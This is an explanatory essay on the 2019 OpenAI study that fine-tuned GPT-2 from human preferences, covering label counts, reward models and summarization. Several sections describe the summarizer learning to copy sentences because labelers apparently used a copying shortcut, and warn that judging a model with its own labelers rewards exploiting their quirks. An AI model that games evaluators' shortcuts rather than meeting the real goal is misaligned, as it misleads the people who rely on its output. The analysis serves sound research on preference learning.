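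The same Scale AI workforce supplied both the training labels and the judgments behind all of these percentages. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that a model has learned what these labelers choose, but not whether their choices match what the researchers wanted.

### Was it 5,000 labels or 2,500?

The paper's introduction and detailed results differ slightly. According to the introduction, after 5,000 comparisons labelers preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 86% of the time and to the one trained on a sentiment classifier 77% of the time. In the detailed results, the 77% is for sentiment but the 86% is for description, and the sentiment figure against the original model is 88%. The introduction may combine the two tasks or repeat an earlier number. OpenAI's post also gives 88% for sentiment and 86% for description, so those are the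 figures to use.

In the conclusion, the authors report good results with 2,500 labels for sentiment and 5,000 for description. In the results section, they report that performance was similar with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels and fell only below 5,000. They add in a footnote that the description model with 2,500 labels did poorly, which they attribute to randomness in reinforcement learning. If they are right, 2,500 labels might be enough for description too; otherwise, the task needs somewhere between 2,500 and 5,000. One failed run on description and one successful run on sentiment are too little evidence to settle this. The safest reading is that 5,000 labels worked on both tasks and that 2,500 may be enough for sentiment.

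The 5,000 labels include repeats, because five different people answered 5% of the queries as a check on agreement. If that share held in these runs, the labels covered only about 4,200 separate comparisons. The count also leaves out the test questions that Scale AI used to find reliable workers, and the answers of workers whose data it discarded. Ziegler and colleagues say that for a short run this extra work can easily exceed the labels used in training, although a company can spread the cost by using the same good workers for several tasks. A team that had not yet found reliable workers would therefore need to pay for considerably more than 5,000 answers.

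### Why so few were enough

A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits of information. Five thousand labels therefore carry at most 10,000 bits, about as much as 1,250 characters of plain text, and much less given disagreement among labelers. This is far too little to teach a network what happiness is or how to write a sentence, so the labels must mostly have pointed to something GPT-2 had already learned.

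There is direct evidence that language models learn about sentiment without sentiment labels. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews, then fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal values. On a standard test of sentences from movie reviews, the classifier matched older baselines after about a dozen labeled examples and beat every earlier result after a few hundred.

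The reason was that one of the network's 4,096 units tracked sentiment almost by itself. A cutoff on that unit alone sorted 92.3% of IMDB movie reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier using all the units. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at 1, the network wrote favorable reviews, and at −1 it wrote mostly complaints, though some contained a cheerful sentence. On a larger set of Yelp reviews, accuracy leveled off after about ten labeled examples and rose just over one percentage point as the number of examples grew 10,000-fold. The flat results between 5,000 and 20,000 labels in the 2019 experiments look similar.

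The 2019 paper cites this work as a possible reason why the style tasks needed so little data, and it probably explains much of the result. But the argument has two gaps. First, sorting existing text is easier than supplying a reward, because training tends to push a policy toward outputs that the reward model overrates. That may be why the style tasks took thousands of labels instead of a dozen. Second, the 2017 study tested nothing like physical description, so the explanation for that task rests on analogy. The analogy is plausible because a model trained on thousands of novels has been trained on a lot of physical description.

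The short outputs presumably helped too. A reward model can detect the mood of a single sentence from a few words, and PPO has to assign credit for a high score among only two dozen tokens. Some errors in a summary, by contrast, can be found only by comparing it with a long article.

The KL penalty also reduced what the reward model had to learn from the labels. It kept the text coherent, so no labels were needed to penalize repetition such as "easily easily easily." It also kept the policy near the reference model, which helped a reward model trained only on the reference model's outputs stay useful. This fits the tie between offline and online labels but can't fully explain it. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, so the labelers would have seen few like it. The reward model must have generalized well beyond its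 examples, which would be possible if it had learned a simple feature such as smiling.

### Why the simulation needed more

Training with the simulated labeler took at least four times as many labels as training with human labelers, even though the simulated labeler never contradicted itself and the humans often disagreed. No experiment in the paper isolates the cause, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

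The most important difference between the two experiments is probably how they measured success. In the simulation, training on the learned reward had to do nearly as well as training directly on the true reward, while in the human tasks the model only had to be clearly better than the original GPT-2. A policy can win 88% of comparisons with the original GPT-2 and still write text that is much less happy than the penalty allows. The tie between 5,000 and 20,000 labels is some evidence that there was little left to gain on the human tasks, but noisy labels or incomplete reinforcement learning could also explain it.

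The simulation also used a model with about a sixth as many parameters, which had probably learned less about sentiment from pretraining and so needed more labels. Its target was odder too, because a review classifier applied to scenes from novels gives scores that partly reflect quirks of product reviews. The reward model had to reproduce those quirks to match direct training, whereas "positive and happy" is closer to an idea that language models learn from ordinary text.

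The simulated labeler's perfect consistency may even have been a disadvantage. If people split 60 to 40 between two continuations, the reward model can learn that the two are close in quality. The simulated labeler always chooses the continuation with the higher score, whether the difference is tiny or enormous. The size of the difference matters because training balances gains in reward against the KL penalty.

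### How many labels current models need

GPT-2 had no training in following instructions, so labels were a practical way to teach it a style. Current models can often adopt a simple style from the prompt, without labels. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared prompting with steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and gave the steering methods 70 preference pairs for each target. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, graded from 0 to 4 how well the output expressed the target.

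Seventy pairs worked well for broad targets such as showing enthusiasm. On sentiment targets of this kind, Google's Gemma-2-9B averaged 1.40 with no steering, 2.87 with a plain prompt and 3.27 with the best steering method. For targets as narrow as including the word "hooray", the same steering method averaged only 1.65 and the prompt 2.57. Across all targets, when scores also counted fluency and how well the model followed the user's request, prompting, which needed no labels, averaged 3.10 and steering 2.56. The 70 pairs were cleaner than anything Scale AI's workers could have supplied in 2019. A language model wrote each pair so that the two answers differed as little as possible apart from the target, and people then checked them.

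Preference labels can also be used to write a prompt instead of changing the model's parameters. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) gave a language model about 20 preference pairs, and it proposed rules that would explain the choices. Their program tested the rules on other pairs, then had a model turn the best ones into a prompt of 150 to 300 words. On seven data sets, they compared this method with DPO training on about 1,000 pairs (900 in one case), using Qwen 2.5 32B. With another language model as judge, the prompt won 75% of the comparisons on average. Raising the number of pairs from 20 to 50 did not reliably help.

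The result is not clear-cut. The prompt and DPO did about equally well against the unmodified model, with average win rates of 70% and 71%. On questions from Stack Exchange, DPO beat the unmodified model more often than the prompt did, yet the prompt beat DPO 83% of the time. Such results are possible if the judge applies different standards to different pairs of answers, and Krishnan and colleagues found that its verdicts were often circular, favoring A over B, B over C, and C over A. Their work supports the more modest claim that 20 pairs can work about as well as 1,000 when a few written rules can capture the preference. On general helpfulness, which a short list of rules can't capture, the prompt beat the unmodified model only 55% of the time, while DPO beat it 70% of the time.

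Very small sets can also fail. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction* (2026) used preference pairs to try to improve a small model's sonnets after supervised training. The model already scored about 41.5 on a measure of overlap with reference poems. Sets of 65 and 97 pairs added less than 0.3 points, and 325 pairs added nothing, perhaps because they covered only 65 different prompts. Results also depend on the method. *DSPA* (2026) introduces another way of steering activations. In its experiments with Gemma models, the method was stable with as few as 100 preference examples and better than DPO when both had 250.

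Broad goals require many more comparisons. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to give better answers to prompts on writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects. An offline method similar to the one from 2019 needed 200,000 labels to match what their improved online method achieved with fewer than 20,000. The labels came from a larger model that imitates human judgments, so the counts for real people could differ. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model of that name, found that the best amount of preference data varied from task to task, so there may be no single right number for a general-purpose model.

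Each 2019 style task had a single target style, which all labelers were supposed to judge by the same instructions. Learning each person's own taste takes more labeled data. In *APM* (2026), a test of how well models adapt to individual users, performance kept improving as the number of users with labeled data rose from 500 to 4,000.

Judging whether creative writing is good is harder still. The data set behind *LitBench* (2025) has 43,827 pairs of stories, according to *StoryAlign* (2026). The best reward model trained on it matched human preferences 78% of the time on the benchmark's own test, but only about 60% of the time on newly generated stories. *RLMR* (2025) used 200,000 human-labeled comparisons to train its reward model for creative writing.

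Adding data may not solve this problem. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers, using readers' votes as labels. With more data, the models steadily got better at spotting flawed answers, and the larger models also got better at recognizing correct answers, but results on tests of subjective preference showed no such trend. Wang and colleagues suggest that more training made the models less swayed by features such as length, which some of these tests rewarded. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) removed such cues by pairing grammatical, factually accurate texts of equal length. Standard reward models then did little better than chance at predicting which text people preferred.

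## What did the summarization models learn to do?

When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 only on human preferences, it learned to summarize by copying whole sentences from the text. They call these models "smart copiers" because the models usually skipped greetings and other uninformative openings. The copied summaries were much more accurate than those from the team's other models, but the researchers had hoped for a model that would put the main points in its own words.

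A summary is extractive if it consists of sentences lifted from the text, and abstractive if it is newly written. Several earlier systems had a built-in mechanism for copying words from the source. The OpenAI team added no such mechanism to GPT-2, so the models learned to copy from training alone.

### The five systems

The team cut long texts to 500 tokens, then moved the cut back to the last line break so that news articles would end with a complete sentence. They also put "Article:" in front of the news articles. As in the style tasks, they adjusted the starting model to favor likely tokens, dividing the raw scores by 0.5 for news and by 0.7 for Reddit, which made the adjustment stronger for news. They kept the penalty coefficient β fixed throughout training.

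They compared five ways of producing a summary:

- Zero-shot: GPT-2 with no further training.
- Supervised: GPT-2 after one pass through the human-written summaries in the training set. The team tried eight learning rates and kept the model that best predicted summaries it had not trained on.
- Preference-trained: GPT-2 after training on 60,000 labels, without the human-written summaries. This is the copier.
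- Combined: the supervised model after further training on 60,000 labels.
- Lead-3: the first three sentences of the text, or sometimes two, since the team shortened them by the same rule as the models' summaries.

### Scores for word overlap

The table gives the average of three versions of ROUGE, which compare a summary with the human-written one. One version counts shared words, another counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and the third measures the length of the longest series of words that both summaries contain in the same order. A perfect match scores 100.

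| System | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| Preference-trained | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| Lead-3 | 11.8 | 31.6 |
| Supervised | 11.9 | 31.1 |
| Combined | 12.5 | 31.6 |

Preference training alone raised GPT-2's ROUGE score by 8 points on news and by less than one on Reddit. It still scored below the supervised model on both data sets, but the supervised model had an advantage because it had trained on the same kind of summaries that ROUGE uses as its standard. The combined model scored highest of the trained models, but on news it beat lead-3 by only 0.05 points, and lead-3 was slightly ahead on shared words and word pairs. The opening sentences of a news article are hard to beat because journalists tend to put the main facts first. A specialized system from 2018 had reached 32.75 on news.

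The Reddit scores are low for every system, partly because people summarize their own posts in unpredictable ways. In one post printed in the paper, a musician gives a long, thoughtful account of what the singer Emma Blackery's music means to them, and summarizes it as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A sensible summary of the post could hardly score well against that.

ROUGE is also a weak guide to the quality of a single summary. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail news articles. They counted a summary as good if people rated it highly and placed it among the best two of the five for its article. Only about 40% of the summaries that ROUGE classed as good met this standard. Averages over thousands of articles are more reliable, so the table probably ranks systems correctly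 when their scores are far apart, but it can't show which of two systems with similar scores writes better summaries.

### How much the models copied

To measure copying, the researchers checked whether each sentence of a summary appeared in the source, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. OpenAI's post lists the share of new sentences for each system, and the remainder is the share copied whole:

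| Source of the summaries | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| Supervised | 3.1% | 16.4% |
| Combined | 6.0% | 30.4% |
| Preference-trained | 71.0% | 97.5% |

Preference training increased copying in both the supervised model and the original GPT-2. It roughly doubled the supervised model's rate, whereas the original GPT-2 went from copying occasionally to copying almost everything on news. The starting rates don't explain this difference, since the supervised news model already copied twice as often as the original GPT-2. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is the KL penalty. In the combined runs, the penalty presumably measured the distance from the supervised model, which had learned to write several short sentences in the style of the news outlets' summary points. Copying long sentences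 would then have moved the policy further from that model and increased the penalty.

The gap between 71% on Reddit and 98% on news may be smaller than it looks, because changing a single word makes a sentence count as new. In summarizing the post about Emma Blackery, the model copied a sentence about her music not being "the most complicated technical death metal stuff" but left out the word "complicated". That sentence counts as new even though it is nearly verbatim. A model that copies each token correctly 99% of the time will reproduce a 30-token sentence intact only 74% of the time, compared with 97% of the time if its per-token accuracy is 99.9%. The Reddit model also sampled its words with more randomness than the news model, which makes copying errors more likely. Both models may therefore have followed much the same strategy, with the Reddit model making more errors.

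### An example: the grounded solar plane

One of the printed news articles is about Solar Impulse 2, an experimental plane that was trying to fly around the world without fuel. The article's first sentence reports that the weather has grounded the plane in China, and the second says that a planned overnight stop in Chongqing has turned into a stay of two and a half weeks. The copier's summary consists of these two sentences, word for word.

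GPT-2 without further training wrote one sentence of its own, which is nearly right: "The plane has been grounded in China for two weeks because of bad weather." The supervised model wrote three short sentences that mention the plane's departure from Abu Dhabi on March 9 and its aim of proving the power of renewable energy. The human-written summary also includes this aim, but the copying model's summary does not.

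The combined model gave the most detail but made a mistake. In the article, two pilots, Bertrand Piccard and Andre Borschberg, take turns flying the single-seat plane. The article also mentions a team of more than 60 people. The model's summary says the team takes turns flying, which wrongly combines details that all appear in the article.

### What was smart about the copying

On the Solar Impulse article, the copier did much the same as lead-3, but in general it didn't just take the first sentences. The researchers plotted where the copied passages came from in 256 randomly chosen texts and found that the positions varied. They wanted to know whether the later starts were justified.

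The researchers counted how often a summary began with the first three words of the text. The copier's summaries did so for 28.3% of Reddit posts and 77.6% of news articles. The researchers then looked only at texts whose opening would make a poor start to a summary. These were Reddit posts beginning with "hi", "hello", "hey", "ok", "okay" or "so", and news articles with a colon within the first three words, such as one that begins "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown". The rates fell to 0.2% and 1.4% for these texts.

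Ziegler and colleagues warn that they cannot establish whether preference training taught the model to recognize a useless opening. GPT-2 already avoided such openings before it was trained on any human labels. Its summaries began with the text's first three words for 1.3% of all Reddit posts and for none of those with a greeting. The corresponding rates for news were 10.4% and 1.0%. The post about Emma Blackery begins with "Okay" and a remark about why its author is posting on Reddit. Both the copier and GPT-2 without preference training skipped that paragraph and began with the next one, where the author explains that they are a musician.

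A reward model that scored all copied sentences equally could produce this behavior. Under the formula for the best policy, if two copied summaries get the same score, the one that was ten times as likely under the original GPT-2 remains ten times as likely. Fine-tuning would therefore make GPT-2 copy more while preserving its existing tendencies for where to begin a summary.

Judging by the news figures, the human labels may have taught the model a little more than this. Overall, fine-tuning made summaries about seven times as likely to begin at the start of the article. Among articles that opened with a label, the share that did so hardly changed, from 1.0% to 1.4%, although the model had gone from copying 8% of its sentences to copying nearly all of them. But only 297 news articles opened with a label, so the change is from about three articles to about four. The Reddit test covered 3,762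 posts, but GPT-2 never copied a greeting there even before fine-tuning. There is good evidence that the fine-tuned model skipped useless openings, but only weak evidence that it learned to do so from people.

### Which summaries were true

The researchers read 30 summaries per system for each data set and counted those that contained only statements supported by the source text. The percentages in the table are 95% confidence intervals for the true rates.

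| System | Accurate out of 30, Reddit | Accurate out of 30, news |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 6 (10–37%) | 6 (10–37%) |
| Supervised | 8 (14–44%) | 19 (46–78%) |
| Combined | 11 (22–54%) | 20 (49–81%) |
| Preference-trained | 26 (70–95%) | 29 (83–99%) |

The paper's text describes the copier as "90% and 95% accurate", which loosely approximates 87% and 97%. The exact percentages mean little with so few summaries, but the copier's lead is convincing because its ranges don't overlap with any other system's. The differences between the supervised and combined models are too small to show that either was more accurate.

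The researchers did the judging themselves, and a copied summary is easy to recognize, so in many cases they probably knew which kind of model they were grading. They often labeled results during the project to see how their models were doing, because they trusted themselves to label honestly, but they felt uneasy about publishing such numbers, and this check is the only one they reported. The risk of bias is smaller here than in a judgment of overall quality, because whether an article supports a statement is mostly a factual question.

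The abstractive models tended to swap names or merge sentences that didn't belong together. An article on a boxing match between Floyd Mayweather and Manny Pacquiao describes Mayweather as famous for his extravagant lifestyle and undefeated record, and gives Pacquiao's age as 36. The combined model's summary mixes up the two men, crediting the lifestyle and the record to "the 36-year-old boxer". GPT-2 without further training made worse errors. In a Reddit post about a discrepancy in an election count, the poster argues that nobody yet knows the cause. GPT-2's summary adds that voters "were not eligible to vote on election night", which has no basis in the post.

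Other models had similar faults. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Wojciech Kryściński and others found inconsistencies with the source in 30% of the summaries they sampled from supervised models.

### The trade between truth and paraphrase

GPT-2 could write true summaries by copying, but the summaries it wrote in its own words were fluent but rarely true. OpenAI describes the advantage of copying as "truthfulness" and says the paraphrased summaries look plausible but are "often lies". The labelers, whose instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, clearly preferred the copying model's summaries to those of the abstractive models.

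Further training on preferences did little to ease this constraint. The combined model trained on as many labels as the copier. It copied about twice as many sentences as the supervised model, but its summaries were accurate for only three more Reddit posts and one more news article. Its training gave it an incentive to avoid false statements but apparently didn't teach it to paraphrase accurately.

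Copied sentences can mislead too. The post about the election count includes a hypothetical example, introduced by "E.g.", in which a machine shows 120 votes and the officials report 100. The copier's summary begins with that example but omits the "E.g.", so it reads like a report of what happened. The summary then runs out of space mid-sentence, before reaching the post's main argument.

A count of true statements also doesn't show what a summary leaves out, so a model could score well by copying one trivial sentence. Newer tests are designed to prevent this. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests from a team led by Connie Tao, Dipanjan Das, Lukas Haas and Sasha Goldshtein, includes a test of how well answers keep to a given document. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim in it that needs support. A second check then fails answers that are true but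 too vague to be useful. For example, if a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind power, an answer that calls it clean and mentions "some challenges" fails. The 2019 copying model would seldom have been this vague, since news sentences are full of specific facts, but it might have failed when it copied the wrong sentences.

### Did other models trained on human ratings copy?

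Böhm's group, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University, was also training summarizers on a reward learned from people. It used the same collection of news articles as OpenAI and published in the same month. The group learned its reward from existing ratings of 2,500 summaries, with five workers rating each one. The researchers note that leading supervised systems trained on 287,000 pairs of articles and summaries. They tried predicting the ratings directly and predicting which of two summaries had the higher rating. The second approach, a two-way version of OpenAI's loss, generally worked better.

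Böhm and colleagues used this reward to train two systems, and the design of each largely determined how much it would copy. The first can only select sentences from the article, so its summaries are entirely copied. It also received a small extra reward for each of the article's first three sentences that it selected. They thus built in copying and a preference for opening sentences, two habits that GPT-2 acquired in training, at least on news.

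The second system selects sentences and passes them to a separate network that rewrites them. Only the selection step was trained with the learned reward. The rewriting network was trained on human-written summaries and then kept fixed, so it could not have started copying even if copying earned a higher reward. The study therefore doesn't show whether a reward learned from people leads to copying when the reward can also shape the rewriting.

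Its results fit the 2019 pattern in two ways. First, when the researchers replaced ROUGE with the reward learned from human ratings in the second system, the average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 on a scale from 1 to 3, while all three ROUGE scores fell. Second, people rated the copied summaries higher than the rewritten ones. The system that only selects sentences averaged 2.52, compared with 2.20 for the second system. This comparison is rough because the averages come from separate tests with different raters and different numbers of articles (30 and 20), and only the raters of the rewritten summaries had to consider grammar and faithfulness.

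Böhm and colleagues suggest that occasional factual errors lowered the ratings of the rewritten summaries. In the article they use as an example, the boxer Mayweather was almost two hours late for a workout and another boxer, Pacquiao, promised to be on time. In the generated summary, Mayweather makes the promise.

### How faithful are summaries by recent models?

Recent models can paraphrase a news article with far fewer errors than GPT-2 made, so the tradeoff between copying text and inventing facts was largely a limitation of 2019 models. The newer models still add or distort information, at rates that depend heavily on the texts and on what counts as an error.

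*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test on news. In February and March 2026, the researchers collected 41,331 summaries from the AI features of the browsers Chrome, Edge and Comet, and had GPT-5.5 check each sentence against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the other 14.7% could not be verified from it. A typical summary had about ten sentences, so one or two lacked full support, and many of these summaries would have failed the check that the OpenAI team applied in 2019. But the faults were mostly minor. When the researchers examined 90 summaries by hand, they found mainly imprecise wording and added background that tended to be correct. Invented claims made up less than 1% of sentences.

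Hallucination rates vary widely in tests that grade whole summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* lists rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model. Vectara, which sells tools for detecting such errors, tested models on more than 7,700 articles, some far longer than the 500 tokens GPT-2 received. Its own detector flagged 3.3% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the lowest rate, but over 10% of those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were stronger models overall. These numbers depend on unreliable automatic judges. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that both specialized detectors and language models acting as judges still struggle to identify unsupported statements. The two judges chosen for *The FACTS Leaderboard* agreed with human raters on 76% and 72% of test cases.

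In the first half of 2026, people still summarized harder material better than models did. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models. The sources included very long documents, groups of related articles and European laws in 24 languages. Raters who didn't know which summary was human-written ranked the human one higher in 66% to 90% of pairings, depending on the model. They found the human summaries more faithful and more informative, although GPT-5.4 and Claude wrote more coherently. The models also followed the source's order more closely than the human writers did.

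The same study shows a problem with judging a summary only against its source, as the OpenAI team did in 2019. This standard favors copying, because human writers often add context that is true but missing from the text. On a set of science news summaries, where the instructions invited explanations of technical terms, the human versions scored below the models' average when judged only against the source. Their scores recovered when the researchers also checked claims against outside knowledge.

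## Did the labelers want what the researchers wanted?

For summaries, the labelers wanted only part of what the researchers wanted. Both groups wanted summaries to be accurate, but the labelers chose copied sentences over almost everything else, including human-written summaries that the researchers considered better. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this happened because copying is the easiest way to be accurate and because labelers in a hurry can check for it quickly. The first reason probably explains much of the result for news. On Reddit posts, there is fairly good evidence that labelers and researchers judged by different standards, but no direct evidence that copying was the difference.

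### How the labelers ranked the systems

The researchers compared two systems at a time on 1,024 texts, with one summary from each system per text. Three labelers chose the better summary, following the same instructions as in training, and the majority vote decided.

| First system against second | Won by the first, Reddit | Won by the first, news |
|---|---|---|
| Copier against GPT-2 with no further training | 96% | 91% |
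| Copier against supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Copier against combined model | 80% | 74% |
| Copier against human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Copier against lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Lead-3 against supervised model | 97% | 89% |
| Lead-3 against combined model | 75% | 85% |
| Lead-3 against human-written summaries | 97% | 89% |

As in the style tasks, the majority rule exaggerates the differences. If all texts were alike and labelers voted independently, a system would need only about 75% of the individual votes to win 84% of the articles, and a system that won 40% of the articles would have about 43% of the votes. So the labelers only slightly preferred lead-3, which takes an article's first three sentences, to the copier, which had trained on 60,000 human choices. With 1,024 texts, though, the copier's losses are unlikely to be chance.

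Labelers preferred lead-3 to the human-written summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news, and they preferred it to the supervised model's summaries at the same rates. The supervised model had learned to write like the humans, but many of its summaries contained false statements. If the labelers were checking facts, the human summaries should have done noticeably better against lead-3 than the model's did, unless they had serious faults of their own. Lead-3 won so often on Reddit that a difference would be hard to see there, but the news results left some room for one.

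### Were the human summaries any good?

The researchers thought so. In its post, OpenAI says they found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. OpenAI gives no numbers for this judgment, and the accuracy check covered only the models' summaries.

The paper prints three randomly chosen Reddit posts with their human summaries, and one of the three supports the labelers' judgment. The summary of a musician's post is a joke, "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and almost any sentence copied from the post would be more informative.

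The other two examples support the researchers. In one post, a viewer describes a television series that was very good for three seasons and terrible in the seventh. The human summary goes through the seasons in order and ends with "seven sucked massively". The copier's summary is four sentences about the early seasons and a favorite character, so a reader would think the viewer simply loved the show. In the post about the election count, the human summary gives the main argument, which the copier's summary omits.

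Three posts are too few to show how good the human summaries were in general. But the labelers preferred the copier's summary to the human one on 96% of the Reddit posts, so unless nearly all the human summaries were as bad as the one about Emma, the labelers must have rejected many good ones.

### What the instructions asked for

The instructions for labelers were short. For Reddit posts, a good summary was useful in general, made sense on its own, and "accurately states the important points of the text". A bad one contained information that doesn't appear in the text. The news version added a warning against quotations that aren't verbatim in the article.

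Neither version mentions copying or asks for a summary in new words. According to the paper, the team also told labelers to penalize redundancy, but that isn't in the printed instructions either. The researchers may have conveyed it through the roughly 100 example comparisons they labeled for Scale AI.

A labeler who followed these rules exactly would often choose copied sentences, because the opening of a news article is true, contains the main facts and makes sense on its own. The same labeler would have to mark down some good human summaries. For example, the summary of the television series calls the fourth season "pretty meh", an opinion that the post doesn't state. The person who wrote the post could confirm that opinion, but the labelers couldn't because they had only the text.

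The news articles may have caused a further problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. The team cut each article to 500 tokens, and the description of the procedure suggests that labelers read the shortened version. The human summaries were based on the full article, so some probably contained true facts from the missing part. Those facts would have looked invented to labelers.

### Was copying just the easiest way to be accurate?

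According to the first explanation, copying began by accident, with GPT-2 occasionally copying a sentence before preference training. The copied summaries were accurate, so labelers tended to pick them, the reward model learned to score them highly, and reinforcement learning made them more common. On this account, the labelers followed the team's instructions, and copying increased because those instructions did not ask for anything more.

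This explains why the labelers preferred the copier to the other models, whose summaries were often false. Ziegler and colleagues didn't think it explained why the labelers also preferred copied text to human summaries, which the researchers believed were accurate.

Later evidence suggests that the researchers overrated the human summaries of news articles. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to the same news data with newly trained labelers, who rated summaries from 1 to 7. Six of the nine authors had also worked on the 2019 paper. The new labelers also preferred lead-3, giving it an average of 6.23 against 5.54 for the human summaries. Most of this gap came from length, because lead-3 was about 50% longer and covered more of the article. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that at equal length lead-3 would score 5.68, only slightly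 above the human summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues suspected a labeling error and reviewed 143 of the judgments. In 20 of them, the labeler had scored lead-3 at least three points higher than the human summary. Thirteen of those 20 human summaries left out a key point, often because the news sites had written them for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been reasonable and that these human summaries are a questionable standard.

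The researchers also measured how often they and the labelers chose the summary that copied more from the original text. For pairs of Reddit summaries written by the same supervised model, the labelers did so 58% of the time and the researchers 62%, where 50% would mean no preference. So even careful judges who did not want to reward copying slightly favored it, presumably because a model makes fewer mistakes in phrases it copies.

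The first explanation fits the Reddit results less well. In 2019, labelers preferred lead-3 to the human summaries on 97% of posts, but Stiennon and colleagues reported in 2020 that simple copying baselines did poorly on Reddit with their labelers. This difference would make sense if the 2019 labelers had been unusually fond of copying. But Stiennon and colleagues had also removed many bad human summaries, which muddies the comparison. They kept only summaries between 24 and 48 tokens long, which would have excluded the one about Emma, because they had found that very short summaries were usually poor.

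### Did labelers check for copying to save time?

The second explanation is that the labelers took a shortcut. A labeler can judge a copied sentence by finding it in the article, but judging a paraphrase requires understanding the article and comparing the claims one by one. OpenAI describes the resulting rule as "if the summary copies, then select it", and says it suited labelers who wanted to work as quickly as possible.

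The researchers inferred this from the results. They report no interviews with labelers and no record of how long each decision took. In the introduction, they say only that "some labelers" may have checked for copying in this way.

The rule fits most of the win rates. Lead-3, which only copies, did best against the copier, followed by the combined model, which copied more than the other opponents. But the combined model was also slightly more accurate than the supervised one, so its better results fit the first explanation too.

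The comparisons with lead-3 are harder to explain by copying alone. On news, the copier took nearly all of its sentences from the article, so a labeler who looked only for copying should have rated the two systems nearly equal, but the labelers preferred lead-3 on 60% of articles. On Reddit, the copier reproduced fewer sentences exactly, so it should have lost by more, but it did slightly better than on news. The labelers must have cared about something besides copying, such as length, coverage or whether the summary started at the beginning of the text.

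A direct test would have a careful writer paraphrase the copied sentences at the same length, then ask labelers to choose between the two versions. Labelers who cared about accuracy would have no preference, while those who used the shortcut would choose the copies. The paper's closest comparison is with the human summaries, but these also differ from the copied ones in length, style, coverage and sometimes accuracy.

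### What the agreement rates show

The team also measured how often people picked the same output. It used 100 sentiment queries and 100 Reddit summary queries, each with four outputs from GPT-2 before preference training. Five labelers had answered each query, and two authors then answered it too.

| Who is compared | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random picks | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
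| An author and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

The paper's main text misreports these figures. It says that authors and labelers agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit, but in the table those are the rates between two labelers. The error makes the labelers seem closer to the authors on summaries than on sentiment, when the table shows the opposite.

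On sentiment, the labelers agreed with the researchers more often than with one another, as one would expect if everyone had the same idea of a happy sentence and the labelers made more random mistakes. On Reddit summaries, however, the labelers agreed with one another 46% of the time and with the researchers only 38%, which suggests that the labelers shared a standard that the researchers didn't.

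That eight-point gap is weak evidence by itself. The paper doesn't define its margins, but they are probably standard errors and not the wider 95% intervals, because a rate of 61% measured on 100 queries has a standard error of about 5 points. If the two estimates were independent, a difference of eight points or more would occur by chance about one time in seven.

A better test is to ask how often authors and labelers would agree if they differed only in care. Suppose each query has one right answer, which a person picks with probability p, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Two people with probabilities p and q then agree at this rate:

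agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / 3

On Reddit, two authors would agree 61% of the time if each were right 77% of the time, and two labelers would agree 46% of the time if each were right 65% of the time. An author and a labeler with those accuracies should agree about 53% of the time. They actually agreed 38% of the time, more than two and a half standard errors lower. For sentiment, the same calculation gives 47%, and the actual rate of 44% is well within the margin of error.

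So random carelessness accounts for the sentiment figures but probably not for the Reddit ones. The model is crude because it assumes that all queries are equally difficult and all wrong answers equally tempting. It also doesn't show what the labelers were looking for. GPT-2 seldom copied whole sentences from Reddit posts before preference training, so whole-sentence copying can't have decided the choice in most of these queries. The labelers may have favored summaries that shared many phrases with the post, or longer ones, or something else.

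Higher agreement among labelers would not have been reassuring. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. The Scale AI workers had to answer quickly because most summarization labels came in while the model was training. If they all used the same shortcut, they would have agreed with one another while missing what the researchers wanted.

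### Testing a model on the people who trained it

As in the style tasks, the judges came from the workforce whose choices had trained the model. The researchers warn that this rewards the policy for exploiting any quirks of the labeling process, and they printed samples so readers could judge for themselves.

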